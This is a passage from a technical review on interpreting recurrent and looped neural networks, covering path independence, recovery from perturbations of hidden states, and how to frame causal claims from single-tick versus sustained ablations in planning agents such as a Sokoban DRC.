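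Most of the analysis concerns two tasks. In the prefix-sum task, the network receives a string of zeros and ones and must report, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It trains on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and is tested on longer ones. In the maze task, the network receives an image of a maze and must mark the shortest path between two squares. It trains on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares and is tested on larger ones.

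To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues devised the Asymptotic Alignment (AA) score. For two problems, the calculation goes like this:

1. Start the network from its usual state, often all zeros, and run it on each problem until it settles or reaches its iteration limit. Keep the two final states.
2. Run each problem again, starting from the final state of the other problem.
3. For each problem, compute the cosine similarity between its final state in the first run and in the second. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.
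4. Average the results. A score of 1 means that the starting state made no difference to the direction of the final state.

In practice they use larger batches and ten starting states per problem. Step 2 amounts to activation patching of the entire hidden state at one tick, with another problem as the donor. A high AA score means the patch does little to change the state the network settles into.

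States borrowed from other problems might happen to be easy to recover from. Anil and colleagues therefore also searched for harmful starting states, using an optimiser that tried to push the final state as far as possible from the original one. They did this on 13×13 mazes and 64-bit strings:

| Network | AA score | Accuracy | AA score after search | Accuracy after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
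| Maze, path dependent | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Maze, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Prefix sum, path dependent | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Prefix sum, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

An optimiser that controlled the whole starting state made the path-dependent networks fail every time and had no visible effect on the others, though the search may have missed some harmful states.

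Across many trained networks, higher AA scores went with higher accuracy when the networks ran for long enough. To test whether path independence causes the better accuracy, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks with one change at a time. Two changes were meant to raise path independence:

- **Mixed initialisation.** Half the training examples started from zeros and half from random noise.
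- **Randomised depth.** The number of iterations varied during training, from 3 to 63 for six of the networks and from 32 to 64 for the other six.

A third change, the alignment penalty, was meant to lower it. Training ran the network on each example from three random starts and penalised the network when the final states pointed the same way.

Mixed initialisation and randomised depth made networks strongly path-independent and improved accuracy on strings of the training length and longer. The penalty lowered AA scores and accuracy. Half the networks trained with mixed initialisation ran for only six iterations per example in training, and some did poorly with that many. Given many more iterations in testing, they reached perfect accuracy at the training length and nearly perfect accuracy on 64-bit strings.

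These experiments make a causal link more plausible than the correlation alone does, but each change could also affect accuracy in other ways. Randomised depth, for example, directly trains a network to handle different numbers of iterations. The authors also list the small number of tasks as a limitation, although they report the same correlation on blurred digits, matrix inversion and a simple graph task.

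Path independence does not require a fixed point. One maze network had an AA score of 0.99 and solved 99.98% of mazes, although plain repetition led it into limit cycles. In such cycles, successive states differed by only about 0.5% to 1.5% of their size, so runs that were out of step would have nearly the same cosine similarity as runs in step. In the toy system above, which has a large cycle, two runs one tick out of step would score −1.

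### Maze networks that never come to rest

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) examined the long-run behavior of two existing maze networks in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. DT-Net is a recurrent network trained by Bansal and colleagues, who had hoped their networks would converge to a fixed point. PI-Net is an equilibrium model trained by Anil and colleagues. Each has 0.78 million parameters and was trained on 9×9 mazes.

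Knutson and colleagues let the networks run for 3,400 iterations and analysed the last 400. They treated the hidden states as a cloud of points and used topological data analysis, which counts the separate pieces of such a cloud and the loops in it. A fixed point gives one piece without a loop, and a two-point cycle gives two pieces. They also found cases where the state jumped between two separate loops. For DT-Net, with 100 mazes of each size, the counts were:

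| Maze size | Fixed point | Two-point cycle | Two-loop cycle | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 15 | 79 | 0 | 6 |
| 19×19 | 0 | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| 29×29 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 39×39 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 49×49 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| 59×59 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |

PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze, but DT-Net was more accurate on the largest ones. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99, while PI-Net became less accurate beyond 59×59. The paper reports no correlation between limiting behaviour and accuracy.

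This result counts against the idea that a network must reach a fixed point to solve large problems, but it is consistent with path independence, which allows cycles. Knutson and colleagues tracked where each run ended but didn't compare different starting states on the same maze, so DT-Net could be path independent despite its cycles. PI-Net is the more awkward case because it shows that a network can settle reliably and still give a wrong answer.

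PI-Net also uses a numerical solver to settle. With what Knutson and colleagues took to be the solver's original memory setting, it failed on every 49×49 maze, and they had to give the solver much more memory. Anil and colleagues had observed that networks trained with this solver have trouble reaching fixed points by repetition alone. PI-Net's fixed points are therefore weak evidence about how a network recovers when it runs tick after tick without a solver, as an agent does.

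On 9×9 mazes, the training size, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and 94% for PI-Net when the start was no longer at a dead end. Both networks also did badly on mazes with loops, where running more than 30 iterations did not help. DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including many where that method gives the wrong answer. After an ablation, such a network might return to its original answer even if that answer was wrong.

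*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) trained 64 looped transformers. All of them solved every problem of the length they had trained on and converged well before their last loop. On longer problems, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, so convergence at the training length didn't show whether a network had learned a general method.

The same work proves what it calls tail blindness. Once a network has reached a fixed point, skipping later loops leaves the output unchanged. Ablating those entire ticks therefore gives a null result, but that result isn't evidence about the ticks that brought the network to the fixed point.

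### What follows for a single-tick patch

In a fully path-independent network with a constant input, a single-tick patch can't change the limiting behaviour, whatever the patched component does. A failed patch can therefore wrongly suggest that a component doesn't matter. In the maze network with an AA score of 1.00, the output layers read the solution from the hidden state, but the network still returned to its own solution after a patch replaced that entire state with the settled state for another maze.

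But path independence describes long-run behavior, and an agent acts before then. Anil and colleagues measured AA scores for the prefix-sum networks after 512 solver iterations, whereas DRC(3,3) has three ticks before each move. The first system in this section is path independent even with *a* = 0.99, but 92% of a disturbance would remain after eight ticks. A patch can therefore change a path-independent agent's next move, and that move can change the rest of the episode.

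DRC(3,3) is probably not fully path independent. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that the unfinished paths already in its hidden state can determine which route it settles on for a given board. This looks more like two attractors than slow settling towards one. The network's dependence on earlier steps is harder to interpret, because resetting it at every step would also disrupt a plan that needs many ticks to form.

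Extra thinking time gives a further hint. In experiments by Anil and colleagues, path-independent networks generally kept improving or held steady with more iterations, while the DRC's solve rate levelled off or fell slightly after six thinking steps. But the DRC had learned to act after every three ticks, so a long pause may disturb it for other reasons.

### Stronger recurrent weights in the DRC

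Taufeeque and colleagues changed how well the DRC holds a plan in tests on levels much larger than its 10×10 training boards. The unmodified network solved a zig-zag level at sizes up to 15×15 but no larger. It solved the level with the wall and the detour at 20×20 but failed at 30×30 and 40×40, where the activations faded before the path was complete.

They then multiplied two sets of recurrent kernels by a constant. One set carries activations from the layer below, and the other carries each layer's own output from the previous tick. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the detour level up to 40×40. The plan faded again on larger levels.

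A factor of 1.4 was too large. On the 40×40 detour level, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer backtrack to try other paths. Activations on other squares changed rapidly and randomly from step to step. The paper's main text credits 1.4 with solving a 40×40 level, but the appendix attributes that success to 1.2 and shows 1.4 failing. The 1.2 figure is more credible because the appendix describes the experiments and shows the activations.

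All these tests replaced the action head, which only fits 10×10 boards, with a linear probe that predicts the network's actions with 77.9% accuracy. The probe may have caused some failures on large levels, but it can't explain the fading and looping in the hidden state.

A variant of the two-attractor system suggests why stronger weights help up to a point. Let

$$h^{n+1} = \tanh(g\,h^n + b)$$

where *g* is the strength of the recurrent weight and *b* is an input from elsewhere, such as the negative signal that a wall sends back along a path. With *b* = 0 and *g* below 1, every state fades to zero, like a path that is too long for the original weights. With *g* above 1, the state can hold a positive value. For three values of *g*, the table gives the share of a small disturbance that remains after one tick at *b* = 0, and how negative a constant *b* has to be to dislodge the positive state:

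| Recurrent weight *g* | Disturbance left after one tick | Input needed to dislodge the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 39% | −0.21 |
| 2 | 17% | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3% | −1.30 |

The stronger weight repairs small damage faster but also makes a wrong state harder to leave. This is only an analogy for the DRC, which has thousands of interacting values and chaotic activity that this one-number system lacks. If the analogy holds, strengthening the DRC's recurrent weights would make an erased square on an established path recover sooner, but a complete wrong path installed by a patch would also be more likely to last.

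## Measuring recovery before ablating anything

Before ablating anything, a researcher can measure how fast a network erases a disturbance, even without knowing what any of its components do. The researcher changes the hidden state at one tick, lets the network continue, and tracks how much the disturbed run differs from an undisturbed one. If disturbances about as large as a planned ablation have mostly disappeared by the time of the readout, a null result from that ablation will be weak evidence about the component.

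### Recording the curve

As before, $s^n$ is the undisturbed hidden state at tick *n* and $\tilde{s}^n$ the disturbed one. After a disturbance at tick *k*, the share of it that remains *m* ticks later is

$$r_m = \frac{\lVert \tilde{s}^{\,k+m} - s^{\,k+m}\rVert}{\lVert \tilde{s}^{\,k} - s^{\,k}\rVert}$$

The recovery curve plots $r_m$ against *m*. It starts at 1, and it reaches 0 if the two runs become identical. For DRC(3,3), the procedure could look like this (a proposed design, not a reported experiment):

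1. Run the agent on a level. Save the cell state and output state of all three layers after every tick, along with the observations, the moves and the random seed.
2. Run it again without changing anything. The two runs should agree exactly or to within rounding error, and any difference between them sets the smallest distance the experiment can detect.
3. Go back to the saved state at tick *k* and add a disturbance of known size.
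4. Let the network continue with the same observations and the same random seed, again saving its state after every tick.
5. Compute $r_m$ for the whole state and for each layer separately.
6. Repeat with other ticks, sizes, directions and levels.

If the agent samples its moves, both copies need the same random seed, because different draws would make them diverge even without a disturbance. A shared seed stops helping once one copy uses more random numbers than the other, for example because it finishes an episode earlier. Giving both copies the same fixed draw at each environment step avoids this.

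The recovery curve can depend on which tick is disturbed, even within one environment step, because an earlier disturbance leaves more ticks for recovery on the same board. Early in an episode, much of the plan is still missing, so the agent also has less to use in rebuilding the disturbed part.

Averaging the curves can be misleading. If half the disturbances vanish and the other half persist at full size, the average settles at 0.5, which looks like partial recovery even though no run partially recovered. Plotting individual curves, or at least their quartiles, avoids this.

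### Size and direction of the disturbance

One disturbance should be the same size as the planned ablation, measured as the distance the ablation moves the state. Smaller and larger disturbances show whether the result depends on size. In the earlier system with two attractors, the state recovered from a push to 0.1 but not from a push to −0.1, so a test with only small pushes would have missed the second attractor.

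Random noise is the easiest disturbance to apply because it requires no hypothesis about how the network represents its plan. But the noise spreads over all 19,200 numbers in DRC(3,3)'s hidden state, so its component along any fixed direction is typically only $1/\sqrt{19{,}200}$, or 0.7%, of its length. A network could erase such noise within two ticks and still take ten to restore a push removed from its plan.

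A researcher should therefore also disturb the state along a plan direction, either by removing a push from every path channel that holds it, with the right offset for each, or by adding part of the difference between two runs in which the agent plans different routes. As a control, the researcher can add random noise of the same total size to the same channels and squares. If the plan disturbance fades more slowly than the control, the difference has to do with the disturbance's content, not its size or location.

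The right size and placement of the noise also depend on how the network stores its state. The output state *h* always lies between −1 and 1, so large noise can produce values that never occur in normal play. If the noise goes into *h* alone, a fast recovery may show only that the cell state *c* held a copy of the information.

Some directions can recover much more slowly than the rest. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) gives an example from small, untrained transformers that apply one block of layers repeatedly. Each of 32 channels keeps a fixed fraction of its old value at every pass and adds new content. The network settled in 168 passes when every channel kept half of its old value, but took 1,535 when one channel kept 99% instead. A random disturbance of the slower network would fall mostly on its 31 fast channels, so recovery would look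 fast at first.

### Replaying observations or letting the environment respond

After a disturbance, the agent may make a different move and then receive a different board as input. A researcher can either feed the disturbed copy the recorded observations or let the environment respond to its moves.

Replay isolates the network, because any return to the undisturbed run must come from the network and the shared inputs. But after a changed move, the replayed boards no longer follow from what the agent did. The agent may choose to go left and then see itself one square to the right, a mismatch that never occurred in training.

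Letting the environment respond shows what would happen in the game, but it mixes recovery inside the network with effects of the environment. Both copies may push the same box onto the same target by different routes and then see the same board, which makes their hidden states more similar. But if one copy gets a box stuck in a corner, their hidden states can stay different for the rest of the level.

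Both methods give the same curve up to the first changed move, so it helps to mark that move on the plot. Thinking steps extend this period because the board stays the same whichever move the agent would have chosen.

### Distance in the state, the plan or the behaviour

The distance between hidden states includes differences that nothing later in the network uses, so a lasting disturbance may keep the distance large without affecting the plan. A small difference can still affect the plan if it lies in the part of the state that the action head reads.

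A second measure is to decode the plan from both copies at every tick, using Bush and colleagues' probes, and count the squares on which the plans differ. This addresses the question about planning more directly, but the probes are trained on undisturbed states and may be inaccurate on disturbed ones. A third measure is behavioural, either the change in the probability of each move or the number of moves before the two copies first differ.

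A disturbance can also delay a plan without changing it. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* defines convergence time as the first pass after which the decoded answer no longer changes. To measure the delay in a planning agent, the researcher could compare the tick at which the decoded plan becomes final in each copy. If the disturbed copy reaches the same plan four ticks later, whether the delay matters depends on when the agent has to act.

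### The finite-time Lyapunov indicator

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, summarise recovery in one number, the finite-time Lyapunov indicator. It is the average logarithmic growth of the distance between a run and a slightly disturbed copy over *K* steps. If $\delta_j$ is the distance after *j* steps,

$$\lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\ln\frac{\delta_{j+1}}{\delta_j} = \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{\delta_K}{\delta_0}$$

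A negative value means the copies moved closer together, a positive value means they moved apart, and a value near zero means the distance hardly changed. For example, suppose the distance falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 over four ticks. Then $\lambda_4 = \ln(0.0625)/4 \approx -0.69$, and since $e^{-0.69} \approx 0.5$, the distance halved at each tick on average.

Li and colleagues' formula sums the same *K* logarithms but divides by *K* − 1. Over the 1,000 steps they use, this changes the result by 0.1%. Over four ticks it would give −0.92, as if the distance had shrunk to 40% of its previous value at each tick.

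The second form of the equation shows that all the intermediate distances cancel. The indicator depends only on the first and last distance, so it can change sign with the horizon. The earlier system of two numbers, in which damage to *v* spreads to *u* before it fades, illustrates this:

| Ticks since the disturbance | Distance | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 2.06 | +0.72 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
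| 8 | 0.13 | −0.26 |

The same disturbance counts as growing, neutral or shrinking depending on when the researcher stops measuring. For an ablation study, the relevant horizon is the number of ticks between the ablation and the readout.

A very long horizon hides the speed of recovery. Suppose a disturbance starts at 0.001 and rounding error keeps the distance from falling below 0.0000001. Over 1,000 steps the indicator is then about −0.009, whether the network reached that floor in ten steps or nine hundred. The negative sign still shows that the disturbance shrank, but the speed has to be read from the curve of distance over time.

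### Recurrent policies in mazes and arcade games

Li and colleagues applied the indicator to agents that play the same level several times in a row. When an episode ends, the environment resets but the agent keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it has learned about the layout.

Li and colleagues trained agents built on plain recurrent networks (RNNs), gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and Mamba, a newer recurrent design. They trained some with PPO, a standard gradient-based method of reinforcement learning, and others with evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the weights. Some agents had to find their way through 10×10 mazes while seeing only the 3×3 area around them. Others played games from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels, such as CoinRun, Heist and Jumper.

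Once an agent had learned its level, it repeated the same route in every episode, and its hidden state followed a closed loop. Li and colleagues interpret these loops as limit cycles. After training, the indicator's values were concentrated below zero for GRU agents in mazes and Jumper and for Mamba agents in Jumper, while random networks had positive values.

This shows that trained agents and their environments together recovered from small disturbances. It doesn't isolate recovery inside the network, because the indicator measures distance in the joint state of agent and environment. Whenever both copies reach the goal, the environment resets both to the same starting point, which removes the environment's part of the difference. The two hidden states then receive similar observations again. The random networks only partly control for this effect, since an untrained agent probably reaches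 the goal less often and so is reset less often.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues disturbed only the hidden state, adding Gaussian noise at one step of a stable cycle, with several draws per level. In the mazes and most of the Procgen games, the agents left the cycle briefly and then returned to it. In Bossfight and Bigfish they stayed away much longer, and stabilised even partially in only some levels. Li and colleagues attribute this to the moving enemies, projectiles and fish, which prevent the agent from seeing the same sequence of observations in every episode.

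The noise experiment comes closer to testing the network, but two details limit it. Li and colleagues write that the observation stream is "otherwise unchanged", which could mean that they replayed it or only that they did not alter it directly. They also plot the runs along the main directions in which the undisturbed state moves, so the plots would not show a disturbance that persisted in some other direction.

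Li and colleagues also linearised the update of one GRU agent at 50 states along its cycle in a maze, treating the update as a continuous flow without input. All the eigenvalues, which describe growth or decay in particular directions, had negative real parts. They interpret this as contraction, but a network that updates in discrete steps needs a stricter test. A direction that the update multiplies by −1.5 would pass theirs, even though a disturbance along it would grow by half at every step.

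For replay, Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one stable episode and fed them repeatedly to 100,000 copies of the agent, each starting from a random hidden state. Most settled into stable orbits, but not all into the same one. On most of these orbits, the agent chose moves that would not have produced the observations it was receiving. The researchers call these "ghost orbits" because they would break up in the real game. A disturbed run under replay could settle into a ghost orbit and seem permanently displaced, even though the agent would have left that orbit once its own moves affected what it saw.

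The direction of a disturbance also mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues identified the few dimensions of the hidden state that best matched the agent's routes. They then started agents with hidden states from an optimal cycle and randomised some of the dimensions. When they kept only the matching dimensions, agents typically found the optimal route after about 50 steps instead of about 250, but randomising only those dimensions removed the advantage. A test that spread noise over the whole state would probably have underestimated the damage a targeted disturbance can do.

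These agents repeat one route until it becomes a cycle, whereas a Sokoban agent plays a level once, and its plan gets shorter with every push. The Sokoban agent has a moving path to return to instead of a cycle, so its speed of recovery needs to be measured separately.

### Looped language models

Looped language models apply the same block of layers several times before producing each token (a word or part of a word). Each pass through the block corresponds to a tick. Researchers have studied in detail how these models converge, but mostly in undisturbed runs.

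*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* compares the hidden state at each pass with the state after 128 passes, on 256 mathematics problems. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama approached that final state quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. Unlike Ouro, the other three models feed the encoded text in again at every pass. The researchers also trained small variants of Parcae, setting by hand how much of the old state each pass keeps. A variant that kept a quarter remained stable up to 128 passes, though it was trained with at most 16. In a variant that kept everything, the state continued to grow, and predictions got worse beyond the trained range.

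*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports similar results for four sizes of Parcae and for Huginn, using 1,000 text sequences. The change from one pass to the next shrank with depth in every model, most slowly in the largest Parcae. In both works, the networks converged along their usual paths, but this does not establish that they would return to those paths if perturbed.

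Tokens in the same text can settle at very different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts a token in Huginn as converged once its state changes by less than 2% per pass and stays below that level. Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, and position in the text explained little of the variation (a rank correlation of 0.14). This too is an observation of convergence, not a test of recovery, but it suggests that one curve for a whole hidden state can hide large differences between its parts, which in the DRC would be squares and channels.

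In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the state where the loop begins, in eight models of two kinds. Ouro and LoopUS receive the text once, as the starting state of the loop. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of OLMo start from a random state and receive the text again at every pass.

Ouro's answers survived noise as large as the starting state, and LoopUS's survived noise half that size. When the noise was twice as large as the starting state, both models misread requests, and at four times as large they produced broken or unrelated text. Noise fifty times as large as the starting state had little effect on the models that reread the text.

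The difference supports the earlier argument about input injection, but the test was not equivalent for the two kinds of model. In Ouro and LoopUS, noise at the start damages the only copy of the text in the loop. In the others, it replaces one random starting state with a larger one, and they were already trained to work from random starts. Noise added halfway through, with few passes left, would be closer to an ablation and could give a different result.

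Olszowiec and colleagues also measured settling, but it is a poor substitute for a disturbance test. They counted a token as settled if the last changes in its state were less than a quarter as large as the first. By this standard, at least 98% of tokens settled in LoopUS and in the models that reread the text, yet LoopUS was among the easiest to disrupt.

The predicted token often became final long before the state stopped changing. In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of the generated tokens had their final prediction after the first pass. In Huginn, only a third did, and it took 8 to 11 of the 16 passes to reach 90%. A disturbance at the same pass could therefore occur while the prediction is still unsettled in Huginn but almost final in another model.

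### Useful answers before the network settles

The state to which a network eventually returns may not contain the answer. Buehlmaier trained a small looped transformer to copy a symbol across a gap. Each position could see only itself and the one before it, so the symbol had to move along one position per pass. Training always used eight passes. With a gap of six positions, accuracy depended sharply on when the output layer read the state:

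| Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | chance (about 7%) |
| 8 | 100% |
| 9 | 89% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 12 or more | chance |

On two test inputs, the network needed another 56 to 64 passes after the eighth to settle. By the time it settled, the trained output layer could no longer recover the symbol, though a newly trained probe might have. In this network, a disturbance could ruin the answer at pass 8 and still leave the settled state unchanged.

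Buehlmaier didn't disturb the trained network to test this, but did disturb an untrained one after shrinking its state and input to make it especially sensitive. The disturbances grew up to 147-fold over the next eight passes, and then all the disturbed runs returned to their original fixed point. A readout would have shown a large effect during the growth but none after the runs settled.

Networks trained with a varying number of passes depend less on stopping after an exact number of passes. When Buehlmaier drew the number at random from 7 to 16, the trained network could give the answer anywhere in that range, though less accurately than before, and it got worse outside the range. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* describes a similar limit in networks that work through a sequence from beginning to end, solving a fixed number of positions per pass. On sequences of 32 elements,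 one group of networks reached 97% accuracy after 16 passes but fell to 78% after 48. These results come from running undisturbed networks for longer. The researchers also patched single positions, but they did so to trace how damage spreads.

DRC(3,3) acts after every three ticks, so the curve has to be low at the tick when the action head reads the state, or when the agent makes the planned push, even if the network would eventually return to the undisturbed state.

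### Reading the curve

Four simple systems from the earlier discussion of settling give the main shapes that a recovery curve can take. The values are the share of the original disturbance that remains:

| Shape | System | 1 tick | 3 ticks | 9 ticks | 30 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast return | Keeps 50% of the old state | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| Slow return | Keeps 95% of the old state | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
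| Lasting displacement | Adds the input to the old state | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jump to another attractor | Two attractors, pushed from 0.96 to −0.1 | 1.09 | 1.51 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

If the agent recovers quickly from a disturbance, a null result nine ticks after a single-tick ablation is weak evidence about the component. The recovery curve has to be measured with the same kind of disturbance as the ablation, because fast recovery from random noise doesn't guarantee fast recovery from the removal of a component's contribution.

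Slow recovery makes a null result more informative. In the second system, 63% of the disturbance remains after nine ticks. If a planning agent had a similar curve along the plan direction and still made the planned push, the push evidently didn't depend on the part that was still missing. This doesn't prove that the component was irrelevant, because other copies of the plan may have been enough.

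Over a short run, a slow return can look like a lasting displacement. After three ticks, the second and third systems differ by only 14 percentage points. Adding thinking steps extends the curve on the same board. A lasting displacement can be harmless if it lies in a direction that no later computation uses, so the researcher should also check the decoded plan and the next-move probabilities.

When the distance stays high, repeating the test with pushes of different sizes helps distinguish a lasting displacement from a jump. In the third system, halving the push halves the remaining displacement. In the fourth, the effect of a push eventually disappears if the state stays above zero, but any push that takes the state below zero leads to the same distant attractor. Such a sudden threshold suggests a jump. After a jump in Sokoban, the decoded plan might show a complete alternative route, which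 could solve the level just as well and leave the solve rate unchanged.

The distance curve can also be high because the disturbed copy is following the same cycle out of step. If the copy runs one tick late, comparing each of its states with the undisturbed state from one tick earlier brings the distance down to nearly zero.

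## Stating a causal claim with its ticks and its readout

The meaning of an ablation result depends on the exact claim under test. Suppose a researcher claims that component C causes the plan, then finds that zeroing C at one tick leaves the agent's pushes unchanged, while zeroing it at every tick stops the agent from solving anything. The first result seems to refute the claim and the second to confirm it, because the researcher didn't specify which ticks the claim covers.

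The usual recipe for patching doesn't specify timing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes an experiment in terms of a clean input, a corrupted input, a site inside the network and a single number to measure. In a network that runs each layer once, the site also determines when the intervention happens. A recurrent network has the same site at every tick, so the researcher also has to specify which ticks to intervene on, what may change at later ticks, and when to measure the result.

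In social science, Bulbulia (2024) argues in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* that a causal question needs a stated contrast, a target population and an appropriate scale. For an ablation, the contrast is between two kinds of run, the population is a set of levels, and the scale matters more than one might expect.

### Four effects of the same component

Let *R* be a readout taken after tick *T*, and let *S* be a set of ticks up to *T*. Write $R(C,S)$ for the average readout when the researcher ablates C at every tick in *S* and everything else runs freely, and $R(\varnothing)$ for the average without any ablation. The effect of the ablation is

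$$\Delta_R(C,S) = R(\varnothing) - R(C,S)$$

A positive value means that the ablation lowered the readout. Four quantities follow from this notation.

The **single-tick total effect**, $\Delta_R(C,\{k\})$, is the drop after ablating only at tick *k*, so later ticks can repair the damage. The **sustained effect**, $\Delta_R(C,\{k,\dots,T\})$, is the drop after ablating at every tick from *k* until the readout.

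The **effect with later recomputation blocked** compares two runs in which no later tick can rewrite C. One run holds C at the value it had at tick *k*, and the other holds it at the ablated value:

$$H_R(C,k) = R(C\text{ held from }k) - R(C,\{k,\dots,T\})$$

The **joint effect**, $\Delta_R(C\cup B,S)$, is the drop when the researcher ablates both C and a named set of backups B. Subtracting $\Delta_R(B,S)$ gives the additional drop from ablating C once the backups are gone.

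| Everyday claim | Quantity that tests it |
|---|---|
| "C is needed at this moment" | Single-tick total effect |
| "C is needed at all" | Sustained effect over every tick up to the readout |
| "C stores the plan" | Effect with later recomputation blocked |
| "C computes the plan" | Joint effect, less the effect of the backups alone |

The claim about storage is that later computation uses what C held at tick *k*. If the network can rewrite C, the readout could depend on the new value instead, so both runs have to prevent rewriting. The comparison works best while the board stays the same, within one environment step or during thinking steps, because a plan frozen at tick *k* is out of date once a box has moved.

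Blocking recomputation also splits the sustained effect into two parts:

$$\Delta_R(C,\{k,\dots,T\}) = \big[R(\varnothing) - R(C\text{ held from }k)\big] + H_R(C,k)$$

The term in brackets is what the agent loses when C can't change after tick *k*. The other term is the value of what C already held. If the bracketed term is large and the other is small, that would suggest that C matters mainly because of what the network writes into it after tick *k*.

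The claim that C computes the plan doesn't imply that C is necessary, because two channels can both compute the plan, and the agent can then do without either one. Ablating the backups exposes C's contribution, but it doesn't show whether C computes the plan or only passes it on.

A patch can be better evidence of computation if it leads to an answer that neither original run produced. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained looped transformers to start at one entity in a network of linked entities and follow a list of relations in order. In one of their two designs, a fixed position holds the current entity. When they replaced the state at that position with the state from a donor run, the model applied the recipient run's next relation to the donor's entity, so the patched state was an input to further computation.

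The same network shows why a claim that something is "needed at this moment" must specify a tick. Each relation has its turn at a particular pass, and two passes later its internal state looks different, as if already used. Liang and colleagues replaced a relation's state at its turn with this later version, leaving the input unchanged. For the fourteenth relation on long inputs, the network then took the correct step in only 9.4% of cases. Adding back the average difference between the two versions raised this to 93.8%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. The relation was present throughout, but the correct step depended on its state being usable at that pass.

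### Three ticks, any one of which is enough

Suppose that a channel C has three chances, one per tick, to deliver a piece of the plan. Each tick succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the agent needs only one success. An ablated tick delivers nothing. The agent then fails only if every remaining tick fails:

- With no ablation, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999.
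- With one tick ablated, it succeeds with probability 0.99.
- With two ticks ablated, it succeeds with probability 0.9.
- With all three ablated, it never succeeds.

Ablating any one of the three ticks lowers success by 0.009, so the three separate drops sum to 0.027. Ablating all three together lowers it by 0.999. Testing the ticks one at a time and adding up the results would therefore miss more than 97% of the effect.

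The small drops are also hard to detect. In 1,000 trials, the intact agent fails about once, and the agent with one ablated tick fails about ten times. In 100 trials, the ablated agent has a 37% chance of not failing at all.

Blocking recomputation gives yet another effect size. If C keeps what it received at the first tick and nothing is added later, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9. If C is empty and stays empty, the agent never succeeds. The first tick's content therefore raises the success probability by 0.9, and the later deliveries add the remaining 0.099 of the sustained effect.

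Suppose we add a second channel, B, that works like C but independently of it. Ablating C at all three ticks then lowers success by only about 0.001, because B alone reaches 0.999. With B removed, ablating C lowers success from 0.999 to 0. The claim "C is needed at all" is therefore almost false when B is intact, even though C can deliver the plan alone.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses this as a general weakness of counterfactual tests, which count something as a cause only if the outcome would have changed without it. In what philosophers call overdetermination, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Removing one throw changes nothing, so the test finds no cause. In preemption, one rock arrives first, and the other would have broken the bottle only if the first had missed. The test finds the first rock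 but misses the second until the first is removed.

Mueller recommends testing components in combination and activating a component where it is normally inactive. The three-tick example shows how much the second test can help. Ablating one tick of the intact agent lowers performance by 0.009, but restoring one tick when all three are ablated raises it by 0.9.

Such cases may not be common. Mueller notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. Even in the three-tick example, every tick has some effect, but the scale hides it.

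If the researcher records failures instead, the failure rates are 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so each additional ablated tick multiplies the failure rate by ten. On a logarithmic scale, every tick contributes equally, and the single-tick effects add up to the joint effect because the ticks are independent. In a real recurrent network, the second tick starts from the state that the first one left, so the researcher has to test the combinations of ablated ticks.

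### Averaging over orders of removal

The Shapley value is one way to divide the joint effect among the ticks. The researcher considers every order in which the ticks could be ablated, records how much success drops as each tick is ablated, and averages each tick's drops over all the orders. In the example, ablating the first tick reduces success by 0.009, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.9. Each tick is equally often first, second and third, so each has a Shapley value of (0.009 + 0.09 + 0.9)/3 = 0.333.

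The shares add up to the full 0.999, which the single-tick drops do not. But very different systems can produce the same shares:

| How the ticks combine | First removal | Second removal | Third removal | Sum of single-tick drops | Shapley value per tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.333 |
| Each adds a third | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.999 | 0.333 |
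| All three are necessary | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 2.997 | 0.333 |

In this table, all three systems start with a success rate of 0.999 and end at zero. A researcher who saw only the last column couldn't tell whether one ablation would barely affect the agent or make it fail every time. In the first system, no removal lowers success by anything close to 0.333.

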